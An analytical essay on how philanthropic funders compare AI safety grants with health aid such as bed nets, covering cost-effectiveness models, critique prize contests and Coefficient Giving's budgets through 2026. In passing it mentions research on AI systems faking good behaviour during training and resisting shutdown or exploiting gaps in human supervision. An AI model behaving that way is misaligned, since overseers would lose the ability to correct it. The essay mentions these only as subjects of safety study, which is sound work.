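A donor who can estimate a grant's immediate effects may still have no idea whether its effects over centuries are good or bad. Philosophers call this cluelessness. Some forms of it make little difference to an estimate of the grant's value. For example, handing out a bed net changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a descendant of those children could be a tyrant or a great scientist. The donor has no more reason to expect one than the other, so the possibilities cancel out.

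A grant is hard to evaluate when there are real reasons to expect both benefit and harm. An AI safety grant might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make powerful systems easier to sell and bring them sooner. Suppose a donor can say only that $1 billion would change the risk by somewhere between a rise of 0.001 percentage points and a fall of 0.003. The midpoint is a fall of 0.001 points, but a donor who sees no reason to pick the midpoint cannot say whether the grant is better than doing nothing. Greaves and MacAskill consider five versions of the objection, including one based on such imprecise probabilities and one based on possibilities nobody has thought of, and argue that none of them defeats strong longtermism.

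Health aid also has unmeasured long-run effects. Saving a child changes the size of the next generation and may eventually affect economic growth, emissions and politics. At $4,000 per life, $1 billion of nets saves about 250,000 people. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, a change of one in 400 million in the chance of extinction, in either direction, would matter as much as saving all of those people, and no trial could detect it. Greaves and MacAskill set these effects aside. They say nets could be the best way to improve the far future, but think this unlikely. They add that it would be suspicious if the programme that does the most good soon also did the most good over millions of years.

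This reply weakens the claim that nets are the safe choice, but it does not show that AI safety is better. It mainly shows that a fair comparison has to treat the distant future the same way for both. The Cross-Cause Fund's model does not yet do this. Its worked example counts 11,706 lives saved by GiveWell's fund in the first five years, falling to zero after a century, while it counts the catastrophe funds' effects more than 500 years ahead. Rethink Priorities says on its *Frequently asked questions* page that the model leaves out indirect effects and that adding them is a priority.

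Vasco Grilo, a commenter, raised a similar point about animals. Campaigns for hens change how much land farmers use for feed, which may affect far more ants and termites than hens. Grilo asked why the model included effects centuries away but not these. Staff answered that researchers already had ways of modelling extinction and broadly agreed that it would be bad, whereas nobody knew whether the effect on soil animals was good or bad. That is a reason to model extinction first, but it doesn't show that the omitted effects are small.

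The present-lives calculation can also include the chance of doing harm. If $1 billion has a 60% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.002 points, and the cost per life rises from $1,250 to $6,250. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI shows that these odds can be hard to judge even years later. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* page adds that one bad project can damage others in the same field, especially in AI policy, where several groups try to influence the same governments. Bed net campaigns in different countries seldom affect each other this way.

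Slow feedback makes all of these errors last longer. Suppose a health funder splits $100 million a year evenly between two equally promising programmes, and after a year a survey shows that one of them does nothing. Moving all the money to the other doubles the good done from then on, as long as returns do not diminish. A funder of AI safety may learn that a technique fails in the laboratory, but cannot tell whether a $1 billion programme lowered the risk by 0.01 points or only 0.001. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* argues more generally that concentrating on the long term destroys the means by which people make progress. Greaves and MacAskill reply that society could pay for research into which long-term projects work, or save its money until a good one appears. Both options work only if later evidence is better than today's, and the savings would also have to reach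 the field before the danger arrived.

### Budgets that came from a model

Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, following the split the model recommended. That is about a four-hundredth of GiveWell's 2026 grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The model assumes a budget of $200 million.

Donors who use the split rely on the judgement of the people who chose the inputs. One commenter doubted that 46% should go to animal welfare when AI was advancing so fast. Another, Nick Laing, objected that many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risk and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, replied that the project's leader had started out in global health research, that no organisation in effective altruism was unbiased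 on the question, and that publishing the assumptions let critics challenge them one by one.

Rethink Priorities argues that modelling is worth its cost because even a 0.001% improvement could justify spending $1 million on it when a funder is allocating hundreds of millions of dollars. This arithmetic is wrong, since 0.001% of $500 million is only $5,000. On the fund's assumed budget of $200 million, a $1 million model would have to improve the results by 0.5% to pay for itself. If causes differ as much as these estimates suggest, that should still be easy to achieve, but only if the model leads the fund to shift money toward better causes.

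No larger funder appears to have used one of these models to decide how to divide its funding between health and AI safety. Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that decisions across causes often come from intuition, theoretical arguments or a rough split between cause areas.

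## Funders that paid for criticism of their own assumptions

In 2022 and 2023, three funders offered prizes for arguments that could change their minds. GiveWell asked for criticism of its estimates for health programmes. The Future Fund, a new longtermist funder, asked when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. After the Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy offered prizes on the same questions.

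### GiveWell's contest

GiveWell opened its Change Our Mind Contest in September 2022. *Announcing the Change Our Mind Contest for critiques of our cost-effectiveness analyses* told entrants that excellent work might change how GiveWell allocated millions of dollars. GiveWell received 49 entries and identified 100 separate suggestions in them. Two entries won $20,000 each, eight won $5,000 each and the other 39 received $500 each. GiveWell also awarded $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute, a research group whose earlier criticism had helped inspire the contest, bringing the total to $119,500.

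The institute had argued that the income gains from deworming fade over time, whereas GiveWell treated them as constant. GiveWell expected this criticism to lower its deworming estimate by 10% to 30%, and thought it would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding. If $2 million moved to programmes that did only 10% more good, the gain would be worth $200,000 in extra donations. That is more than the total prize money, but the comparison leaves out staff time.

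Noah Haber, one of the two main winners, criticised GiveWell for funding programmes whose best-guess value cleared a threshold, however uncertain the guess. In *GiveWell's Uncertainty Problem* (2022), Haber argues that this favours uncertain programmes and weaker ones, although GiveWell means to be neutral about risk. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. If the funding bar is 10x, many programmes are truly worth 8x, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1x, about 2% of those programmes will seem to clear the bar. If the standard deviation is 4x, 31% will.

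Haber wanted GiveWell to simulate the range of possible results for each programme and base its decisions on a low one, such as the 20th percentile, which the programme has an 80% chance of beating. A commenter objected, much as Shulman had to Karnofsky's model, that Haber's demonstration assumed that the true values followed a bell curve, and that errors in the estimates would matter much less if a few programmes were far better than the rest. Haber replied that the bell curve was only for convenience, and that the proposed rule ignores how good the best outcomes might be.

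That feature would rule out most speculative giving. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths has a 20th-percentile outcome of zero, as does any AI safety grant that will probably achieve nothing. Bed nets could be ruled out too, since even the 25th percentile for GiveWell's grant in the Democratic Republic of the Congo is below GiveWell's 6x bar.

In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), GiveWell rejected a rule that would discount its final estimates for uncertainty. It already discounts weak evidence one input at a time, so a second discount would penalise uncertain programmes twice. For example, a trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%, but GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect. For seasonal malaria medicine, where several good trials agree, it uses the trial result almost unchanged. GiveWell admitted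 that it could not tell whether its discounts were the right size, because it rarely observes the true values.

It also found that it had accepted some inputs too easily. It had reduced its estimate of nets' effectiveness by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide. It thought this difference was mostly noise in the tests, and it may have directed money away from Chad as a result. It had also assumed that rotavirus caused 2% of young children's deaths from diarrhoea in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with 36% in Bauchi in Nigeria. Yet the rotavirus vaccine had cut severe gastroenteritis by 54% in an Indian trial.

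GiveWell planned to correct such inputs and to publish 25th and 75th percentiles for key figures. It would still rank programmes by its best guess, and it did not expect its grants to change much. GiveWell was slow to publish ranges for its final estimates, but it now gives them for grants such as the one in the DRC. Haber's criticism clearly changed what GiveWell checks and publishes, but it had no obvious effect on where the money goes.

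### What later evidence did to the grants

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won the other first prize for a critique of GiveWell's estimate for chlorine dispensers, which let people treat their water where they collect it. In January 2022 GiveWell had recommended up to $64.7 million for the charity Evidence Action to run dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi.

Romer and Romer Present disagreed with GiveWell mainly about how to combine two kinds of evidence. Some trials of clean water had counted deaths directly, but deaths are rare, so the result was imprecise. Many more trials had counted cases of diarrhoea, which are indirect evidence because estimating deaths from them takes several assumptions. For the Kenyan dispensers, GiveWell estimated a 6.1% fall in child mortality from the direct evidence, then lowered it to 5.6%, the most it found plausible given the indirect evidence. Romer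 and Romer Present estimated 8% from the direct evidence and 3.5% from the indirect. They weighted each estimate by its precision, which gave the indirect one about three-quarters of the weight and a combined estimate of 4.6%.

Weighting the models equally would have given 5.75%, slightly above GiveWell's number. *GiveWell's Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), by one of the researchers who had pooled the trials, questions giving most of the weight to the model that does not measure deaths. Whether GiveWell had been too optimistic depended on how the models were weighted, which could not be determined from the data.

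GiveWell expected the critique to change its estimate for the dispensers by 5% to 10%, and did not expect the contest as a whole to add or remove any recommended charity. It later stopped funding the dispensers for other reasons. In August 2024 it decided not to renew the Kenyan part of the grant, mainly because it had less money than expected relative to its opportunities and had raised its bar for funding. Surveys in Kenya then suggested that about 40% fewer people used the dispensers than Evidence Action's monitoring had shown. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) lowers the estimate for the whole grant from 7x to 5x, mostly because of this lower usage.

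More surveys followed, and in *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) GiveWell's staff put the number of users at about a third of their first estimate. They think most of the discrepancy arose because data collectors departed from the written procedure, for instance in choosing which households to visit. GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* confirms the decision not to renew. Evidence Action is closing the programme in Malawi and cutting it back in Kenya and Uganda. It will keep about 9,800 dispensers in Uganda, according to its *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard*.

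None of the six changes that GiveWell listed from the prizewinning critique concerned the number of chlorine users. The critics had GiveWell's spreadsheet, so they could find doubtful formulas, but they couldn't tell from it whether households had stopped using chlorine.

Some programmes did better than their critics feared. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues that a sceptical prior could mean giving less money to New Incentives, which pays Nigerian parents small sums to have their children vaccinated. GiveWell now thinks its first $17 million grant to the charity averted about 8,000 deaths, twice as many as it predicted, mainly because the cost per child was about half the expected $40.

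Akash Kulgod won $5,000 for arguing that adding iron to food in India did less good than GiveWell thought. But Senanayake (2026), in *From ~5x Cash to ~16x Cash*, reports that the estimate for GiveWell's 2021 grant to Fortify Health, an iron charity, has risen from 5x to 12x cash. Senanayake works for the charity, which grew from reaching fewer than half a million people to reaching more than 20 million. The higher estimate doesn't refute GiveWell's critics, because estimates that are too high on average will sometimes be too low, and Kulgod's doubts about how common anaemia is had little to do with how fast a charity could grow.

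### The Future Fund's prize

The Future Fund, led by Nick Beckstead, formerly of Open Philanthropy, began in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its purpose was to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and it announced at launch that it planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By the middle of 2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. About $20 million, or 15%, went to AI, and $30 million to preventing pandemics and recovering from catastrophes. None of its eleven categories was health in poor countries, so its choice of AI over bed nets followed from its mission and not from a comparison of the two.

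In September 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues) gave the probabilities behind the fund's interest in AI and offered money to anyone who could shift them. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
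|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and dies out or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund also offered smaller prizes, from $15,000 to $200,000, for useful work that did not move any probability that far. Beckstead and colleagues thought it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning which of these was true would change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. They set a prize for each threshold but not a budget, so an entrant could not tell which grants would stop if the 15% probability fell to 7%.

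A rough calculation shows how much the thresholds would have mattered to a donor choosing between AI safety and bed nets. It uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and it applies the first probability in the table to AGI built by 2043. It also assumes that every catastrophe kills all eight billion people alive, which biases the result toward AI safety.

| AGI by 2043, and catastrophe if so | Combined risk | Cost per life saved |
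|---|---|---|
| 45% and 35% (both upper thresholds) | 16% | $80 |
| 20% and 15% (the fund's figures) | 3% | $420 |
| 10% and 7% (both lower thresholds) | 0.7% | $1,800 |
| 3% and 3% | 0.09% | $14,000 |

Bed nets in the DRC cost about $4,100 per life saved. A critic could have won $1 million by persuading the Future Fund to lower both probabilities to the lower prize thresholds, and AI safety would still have looked better than nets. Persuading the fund that $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 1% would have weakened the case for AI safety more, raising its cost to about $4,200 per life saved even on the fund's own probabilities. No prize threshold covered the share of risk that $1 billion removes. In the comments under the fund's announcement, one reader wrote that entrants would presumably think some arguments were out of scope, including arguments that little can be done about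 AI risk.

Other readers doubted that the fund was open to persuasion. The probabilities were Beckstead's own and drew on Open Philanthropy's reports, which outside reviewers had already criticised. One reviewer, the economist Dietrich Vollrath, had put the chance of explosive economic growth at about zero. Defenders replied that several reviews objected more to the forecasts' precision than to the forecasts themselves.

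The fund planned to judge the entries itself, without promising to read them all. It also arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term predictions, to look for entries it had wrongly passed over. The contest never reached a verdict, although it had the most serious outside check on the judges of the three contests.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, six weeks before the contest's deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced?* was written by someone who had spent a couple of weeks researching an entry and had set aside five more. Grantees were worse off, because many did not receive money they had been promised, and those who had been paid faced the possibility that FTX's creditors would want it back. The contest did not ask about the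 assumption that turned out to matter most to the fund's grants, which was that FTX could pay for them.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Ten days after the bankruptcy, Schukraft (2022) announced in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that Open Philanthropy would hold its own contest. Open Philanthropy hoped people who had started work for the Future Fund would now share it. The six prizes totalled $225,000, less than half of a single $500,000 prize from the Future Fund.

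*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) invited essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. The judges' own answers ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. A judge at the bottom of both ranges would put the combined risk at 0.5%, and one at the top of both would put it at 22.5%. By the calculation above, AI safety would cost $2,500 per life at the lower risk and about $56 at the higher. Despite this 45-fold difference, both judges would prefer AI safety to nets if they accepted the guess about what $1 billion can do.

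Schukraft reports 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The winners mostly gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared one of the two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that real interest rates would be high if investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, because investors would then have less reason to save. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems' abilities will suddenly grow beyond their makers' control. David Wheaton, who won $37,500, estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI system would by default fake good behaviour during training.

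Alex Bates won prizes from both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy for work on uncertain inputs. In a long chain of steps like Carlsmith's, replacing single probabilities with ranges can make the typical estimate much lower. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. In the middle case, with three steps at each probability, the risk is 0.07%. The average over all cases is 1.6%, the same as using 50% for every step. The ranges therefore matter to a donor who follows expected value only if they also change the averages.

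Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million for the Forecasting Research Institute's future research. Nine months later, it gave the institute a separate $75,000 for a tournament on existential risk, which Schukraft calls the best recent challenge to the funder's view of AI. This suggests Open Philanthropy was willing to support people who might prove it wrong, though it also means one of its most prominent critics depended on it for money.

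Some readers were upset by the list of winners, which they took as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI. When readers asked whether the judges had changed their minds, Schukraft, the contest's organiser, answered that the winning entries, taken together, had not moved the judges' views very much. The contest had sought the best challenges to those views, so sceptical winners were to be expected, and Schukraft notes that the judges rejected some of the winning entries' conclusions. The announcement gave no revised probabilities.

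A judge whose views don't change may be stubborn or may have heard the arguments before, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. GiveWell also chose its own winners, but it published the calculations they criticised, and surveys later tested some of the inputs. Open Philanthropy's first question, about whether AGI would be developed by 2043, will have an answer by then at the latest. Its second, about the risk of catastrophe from AGI, may never have one, because if AGI arrives and no catastrophe follows, the risk could still have been 5% or 50%.

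## Coefficient Giving's bars and budgets, 2022 to 2028

In 2023, Open Philanthropy cut its yearly support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million to $100 million. By the end of 2026, renamed Coefficient Giving, it had promised those recommendations $4.5 billion over three years, roughly four times what it had committed in the previous decade. Its AI budget had also grown several times over. Its published reasons for these changes had more to do with how much money its donors had, or expected to have, than with any new comparison of AI safety and global health.

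### What the yearly figures count

The table shows the sums Coefficient Giving announced and its bar for health and wellbeing grants, in the funder's own units. The AI totals come from its September 2026 update, which covers 2024 onward.

| Year | For GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Health bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $350m | – | 1,100–1,200x |
| 2023 | $100m | – | about 2,100x by October |
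| 2024 | $100m promised, $87m directed | $168m | about 2,100x |
| 2025 | $100m | $351m | about 2,100x, then 2,000x in December |
| 2026 | $175m, raised to $1bn in July | over $1bn expected | 2,000x, then 1,000x from July |
| 2027 | $1.5bn, plus part of $2bn for malaria | – | – |
| 2028 | the rest of the $2bn | – | – |

Most of these figures are commitments, and the grants can come earlier or later. In 2023, two grants to charities that GiveWell recommended, for vitamin A and malaria medicine, totaled $129 million, more than the whole commitment for that year, because GiveWell was still spending money from 2022. By 30 November 2026, according to Reid, Coefficient Giving had funded 30 of GiveWell's recommendations that year for $373.4 million, only a little over a third of the $1 billion. The AI figures are also commitments, and some of the largest grants in them, such as Epoch AI's, cover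 two or three years of work.

The size of the AI budget also depends on what it includes. Technical safety research alone received $46 million in 2024, while the broader category of safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training people and supporting the organisations they join, received $168 million. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, an outside count, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding that year at $63.6 million. Counts based on the public grants database miss some money because it mostly leaves out grants from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied only about 15% of the total in 2024, so differences in category probably explain more of the gap.

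### A smaller fortune and a higher bar

Much of Dustin Moskovitz's wealth was in Meta shares. When share prices fell in the first half of 2022, Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about 40%. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 and, GiveWell reported, the same amount in 2023. In July 2022, Open Philanthropy settled on $350 million for that year.

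In *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) explained how a fall in wealth raises a funder's bar. If the funder could rank every grant it might make over the next 50 years by cost-effectiveness, it would fund them from the top down until its money ran out, and the last grant funded would set the bar. With less money, it would stop further up the list, at a more cost-effective grant. Nobody can write such a list, so staff used a rough simulation, which suggested spending 8–10% of remaining assets each year.

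A 40% cut to the planned $500 million would have left $300 million. Open Philanthropy gave more than that because GiveWell was on course to find at least $600 million of grants that were at least eight times as cost-effective as cash transfers, compared with the $430 million Open Philanthropy had expected. The model was consistent with anything from $250 million to $450 million, and Berger and Favaloro chose a figure in the middle.

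By October 2023 the bar had almost doubled. Open Philanthropy would now pay only about $50 for a year of healthy life, down from about $87 in 2022. It gave several reasons. Its assets were still down by about a third from the end of 2021. It had found more cost-effective ways to spend health money, in newer programmes such as air quality in South Asia and research on diseases of poor countries. It was also reconsidering how to divide its money between health and global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, and expected health to get less than it had planned.

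This last cause is the clearest evidence in these years that bed nets and AI safety competed for money. Until 2022, about 70% of Open Philanthropy's money had gone to health and wellbeing, which here includes farm animals, and 30% to longtermist causes. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, wrote that longtermist causes could use more money than before, just as the assets had shrunk, which made trade-offs "much more direct".

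GiveWell (2023) told its donors that Open Philanthropy's view of its recommendations had not changed, and Open Philanthropy attributed the cut entirely to factors on its own side. But Open Philanthropy warned that this commitment could be its last large one, and GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. Other donors did not fill the gap. In April 2023 GiveWell had projected that they would give $421 million in 2024, but they gave only $307 million. In 2024 GiveWell, short of money, decided not to renew its grant for chlorine dispensers in Kenya.

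### Why GiveWell's share moves the most

GiveWell lost 71% of its yearly allocation although the assets had fallen by only about a third. One reason was that GiveWell's share was easier to change, because Open Philanthropy had already promised its own programme officers about 75% of what it expected to spend on health outside GiveWell in 2024.

The other reason is that programs distributing bed nets and vitamin supplements are easy to expand. In Berger and Favaloro's illustration, a net charity's first $10 million might achieve 1,100x and its next $10 million 1,000x, because the charity can buy more nets for a district with slightly less malaria. A group developing malaria drugs might achieve 2,000x with its first $10 million but only 500x with the next, because few suitable scientists are left to hire. Raising the bar from 950x to 1,050x would therefore halve the net charity's funding but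 leave the drug group's unchanged.

A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the value of the last dollar falls in proportion to total spending raised to the power −e. A funder that spends until the last dollar just meets the bar will then spend an amount proportional to

bar^(−1/e)

If e is 1, doubling the bar halves the spending. Open Philanthropy assumes returns of this kind by default where it lacks data. If e is 0.4, the last dollar loses only 24% of its value each time spending doubles, and doubling the bar cuts spending by 82%. The 0.4 is chosen here to fit the results, but the same value fits both of the large changes:

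| Change in the bar | Steep curve (e = 1) | Flat curve (e = 0.4) | What GiveWell was promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023, from about 1,150x to 2,050x | $350m falls to $196m | $350m falls to $83m | $350m fell to $100m |
| July 2026, from 2,000x to 1,000x | $175m rises to $350m | $175m rises to $990m | $175m rose to $1bn |

Two changes are too few to establish that a curve like this set the budgets, and other things changed at the same time. But they show that GiveWell's allocation could fall by more than two-thirds and then rise nearly sixfold without anyone changing their mind about nets or AI. For the same reason, GiveWell's share doesn't reliably show how Open Philanthropy ranked the two causes.

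### The case for catastrophic risks in 2024

Open Philanthropy began a review at the end of 2022 to advise Tuna and Moskovitz on dividing their money between health and catastrophic risks. It concluded that extra money should go towards catastrophic risks if staff could find good enough grants, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending in that area over the next few years.

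The fall in assets was the first of three developments that had led to this. Grants against catastrophic risks varied more in estimated value than health grants did, so fewer of them were close to the bar and raising it ruled out fewer.

The collapse of FTX had also given Open Philanthropy a reason to spend more on AI safety, even if AI was no more dangerous than before. It had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks, a prediction that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. Without that money, the total it expected from all funders fell by more than half. If the value of the last dollar is inversely proportional to total spending, that drop more than doubled it. Spending more also partly corrected an earlier error, because the expected billions had made the field look better funded than it was.

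After ChatGPT's release, AI risk received far more public attention, but Berger still saw little money from other philanthropists. Governments had begun to pass laws and set up AI safety institutes, so policy grants were more likely to achieve something. Berger had not expected breakthroughs on this scale and now thought it more important to avoid bad outcomes from AI. Some colleagues had expected them and had less reason to change their views.

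Open Philanthropy therefore did change its view of where an extra dollar would do the most good, but two of its three arguments were about how much money was available. It gave no figure for how much good an AI grant does compared with a bed net. It had raised its bar for catastrophic-risk grants after FTX collapsed, but did not publish the new bar.

Spending on catastrophic risks hardly rose in 2023, after growing more than sevenfold from 2019 to 2022. The number of programme staff had only doubled over those three years, and Berger thought the organisation had hired too slowly to use all the opportunities that followed. Total giving rose from over $650 million in 2022 to over $750 million in 2023, so money withheld from GiveWell was not simply redirected to AI grants the next year.

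### The delay in technical safety research

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, published in March 2025, Berger (2025) judged that Open Philanthropy had also spent too little on technical AI safety in 2024. According to Berger, the search for a senior outsider to run the programme had failed, earlier technical grants had been disappointing, and staff had been slow to see that better AI models were making the research more useful. For years, researchers could only reason about how a capable system might resist being turned off or exploit gaps in human supervision. But they could now look for early versions of this behaviour in existing models and test ways to prevent it.

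Open Philanthropy invited proposals and expected to allocate at least $40 million within months. By the end of 2025 it had given $157 million to technical safety through more than 200 grants, over three times the 2024 total, and had shortened its approval process for these grants. In this case, spending rose because Open Philanthropy judged that the research had become more productive.

Berger described a longer change of mind in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Berger had spent most of a career there on health and wellbeing, and was glad that colleagues worked on AI risk but doubted that it was as important or tractable as they believed. Each year, Berger half expected AI progress to slow down, but it continued, and people who had predicted that very capable AI would arrive soon turned out to be more accurate. The evidence included faster growth in the length of software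 tasks that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. By March 2026, Berger thought continued rapid progress was most likely.

This is a change of view about how fast AI is advancing. It makes AI safety more urgent but is not evidence of what a grant can do about the danger. In the letter, Berger also warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because helping new organisations start takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing grants to existing ones.

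In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. It gave two main reasons for the expansion. The head of its AI and biosecurity work, like many experts, now thought transformative AI could arrive within a few years. Coefficient Giving also expected much more philanthropic money to enter the field and wanted organisations to be large enough to use it well. Its biosecurity commitments also rose, from $65 million in 2025 to more than $150 million by September 2026.

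### How GiveWell's grants came to look better

In December 2025, Good Ventures' available assets were about 50% higher than at the end of 2023, and roughly at or a little above their late 2021 level. Yet Coefficient Giving lowered its health bar only from 2,100x to 2,000x. The bar had been much lower in July 2022, when the donors had less money. Coefficient Giving said it had since found better uses for health money, including a fund to reduce lead poisoning and another to promote economic growth in poor countries.

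The $175 million it then gave GiveWell for 2026 owed more to a revised exchange rate between the two organisations' units. The revision had two parts. Coefficient Giving raised its "fudge factor" for the difference in their methods from 1.18 to 1.6. It also put the share of GiveWell's benefits that come through better health at 77%, up from 50%, which matters because it gives health 25% more weight than GiveWell does. Together, these changes multiply the value of GiveWell's grants by

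(1.6 / 1.18) × (0.77 × 1.25 + 0.23) / (0.5 × 1.25 + 0.5) = 1.44

GiveWell's grants therefore looked 44% better than they had under the old rate, although the programmes hadn't changed. A grant rated 9x in GiveWell's units was worth about 2,000x at the new rate, which just met the bar, but would have been worth about 1,390x at the old rate, well short of it. The new rate changed the comparison between two kinds of health giving and did not involve AI.

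### The July 2026 increase

Seven months later, Coefficient Giving raised the $175 million to $1 billion and halved its health bar to 1,000x, close to its 2022 level. That bar is roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's own bar was 6x. $1 million would therefore do about a third more good in the weakest of GiveWell's grants than in the weakest of Coefficient Giving's health grants.

That gain depends on the new exchange rate. At the new rate, GiveWell's 6x is worth about 1,330x, comfortably above Coefficient Giving's bar. At the rate used before December 2025, it would have been worth about 930x, slightly below the bar, and the same reasoning would have favoured moving money away from GiveWell. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its estimates have a wide margin of error, so the bars are a weak basis for deciding exactly how much GiveWell should get. They do suggest that the two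 sets of grants are close enough in value to choose between them on practical grounds, such as which is easier to expand.

GiveWell's recommendations are much easier to expand. Coefficient Giving could meet a large part of its spending target through them without hiring many people, and malaria net campaigns can absorb more money than scientific research or policy work can. GiveWell had also prepared for growth, reporting that its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years.

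Coefficient Giving decided to spend more overall mainly because it expected Good Ventures and other donors to have much more to give in the coming years. This expectation, which rested partly on the volatile assets they held, made waiting less attractive. Suppose health funders have $1 billion for this year and $1.5 billion saved for next year, when they also expect $1.5 billion from new donors. If the value of the last dollar is inversely proportional to spending, next year's last dollar will do a third as much good as this year's. The funders would do more good by spending $1 billion of their savings this year instead, which would bring spending to $2 billion in each year.

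But if the new donors never appear, only $500 million will remain for next year, and charities that have just expanded will lose three-quarters of their funding. Coefficient Giving said it was quite possible that the expected money would not arrive. It accepted the risk partly because charities need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use larger sums.

Coefficient Giving named AI progress as a secondary reason for spending faster, and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to do so as a third. It seems right to rank AI progress below the main reason, the amount of money Coefficient Giving expected to have. AI was already advancing rapidly in December 2025, when Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell only $175 million. By its own account, the amount it expected was the biggest change between then and July.

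### Why shorter AI timelines speed up health spending

Coefficient Giving argues that a fixed sum for health aid, such as bed nets, should be spent before transformative AI arrives. If people manage that arrival safely, the world could become so rich that it needs much less health aid, and money saved until then would do little good.

For example, a donor with $10 million could save 2,000 lives today at $5,000 each. Invested for ten years at 5% above inflation, the money would grow to $16.3 million and save about 3,260 lives at the same cost per life. But if AI has ended the need for such aid by then, it will save nobody. The donor should spend now if the chance of AI ending that need within ten years is above 39%. Over five years, the investment would grow by only 28%, so the threshold would be 22%.

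A catastrophe would have the same effect on the calculation, since money saved for later can't help people who have already died. But AI could also strengthen the case for waiting. If it led to medicines that halved the cost of saving a life, and people still needed help, the ten-year investment would save over 6,500 lives. The chance that the need had disappeared would then have to exceed 69% to justify spending now.

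This argument is only about when to spend money already set aside for health, and gives no reason to set aside more. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years might also want to move part of the health budget to AI safety before it is too late. Coefficient Giving's policy of funding several worldviews prevents that shift from happening automatically.

### Where Berger and Reid differ

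Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the health and wellbeing work, disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, and they think its implications for health grants are less simple than the general argument suggests. But in 2026 they agreed on spending faster.

Berger and Reid disagreed about whether GiveWell deserved more support than its cost-effectiveness justified. Berger saw some added value in balancing Coefficient Giving's riskier grants with safer programmes backed by strong evidence, as a modest form of worldview diversification. Reid thought the comparison of bars already captured the benefits. If GiveWell's last grant scored 950x and Coefficient Giving's scored 1,000x, Reid would have reason to prefer Coefficient Giving's grant, while Berger might still choose GiveWell's. A 5% difference hardly matters when the estimates are this rough, but the disagreement would matter more if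 GiveWell's grants fell clearly behind.

### Another $3.5 billion

Coefficient Giving described the July increase as "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state". On 30 November 2026 it added $3.5 billion. Of this, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's usual grants in 2027, 50% more than in 2026, and $2 billion is for additional malaria work in 2027 and 2028.

Reid wrote that the reasoning was largely the same as in July, but he now said the increase was "driven primarily" by Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to spend faster. He thought this made sense given the expected future funding and the time charities need to grow. He did not mention AI progress as a reason. The change of emphasis does not necessarily mean that anyone had changed their mind, but it is a reminder that the staff only recommend grants. Berger had written in 2024 that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved and that some decisions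 the staff would once have made alone now reflected the donors' views.

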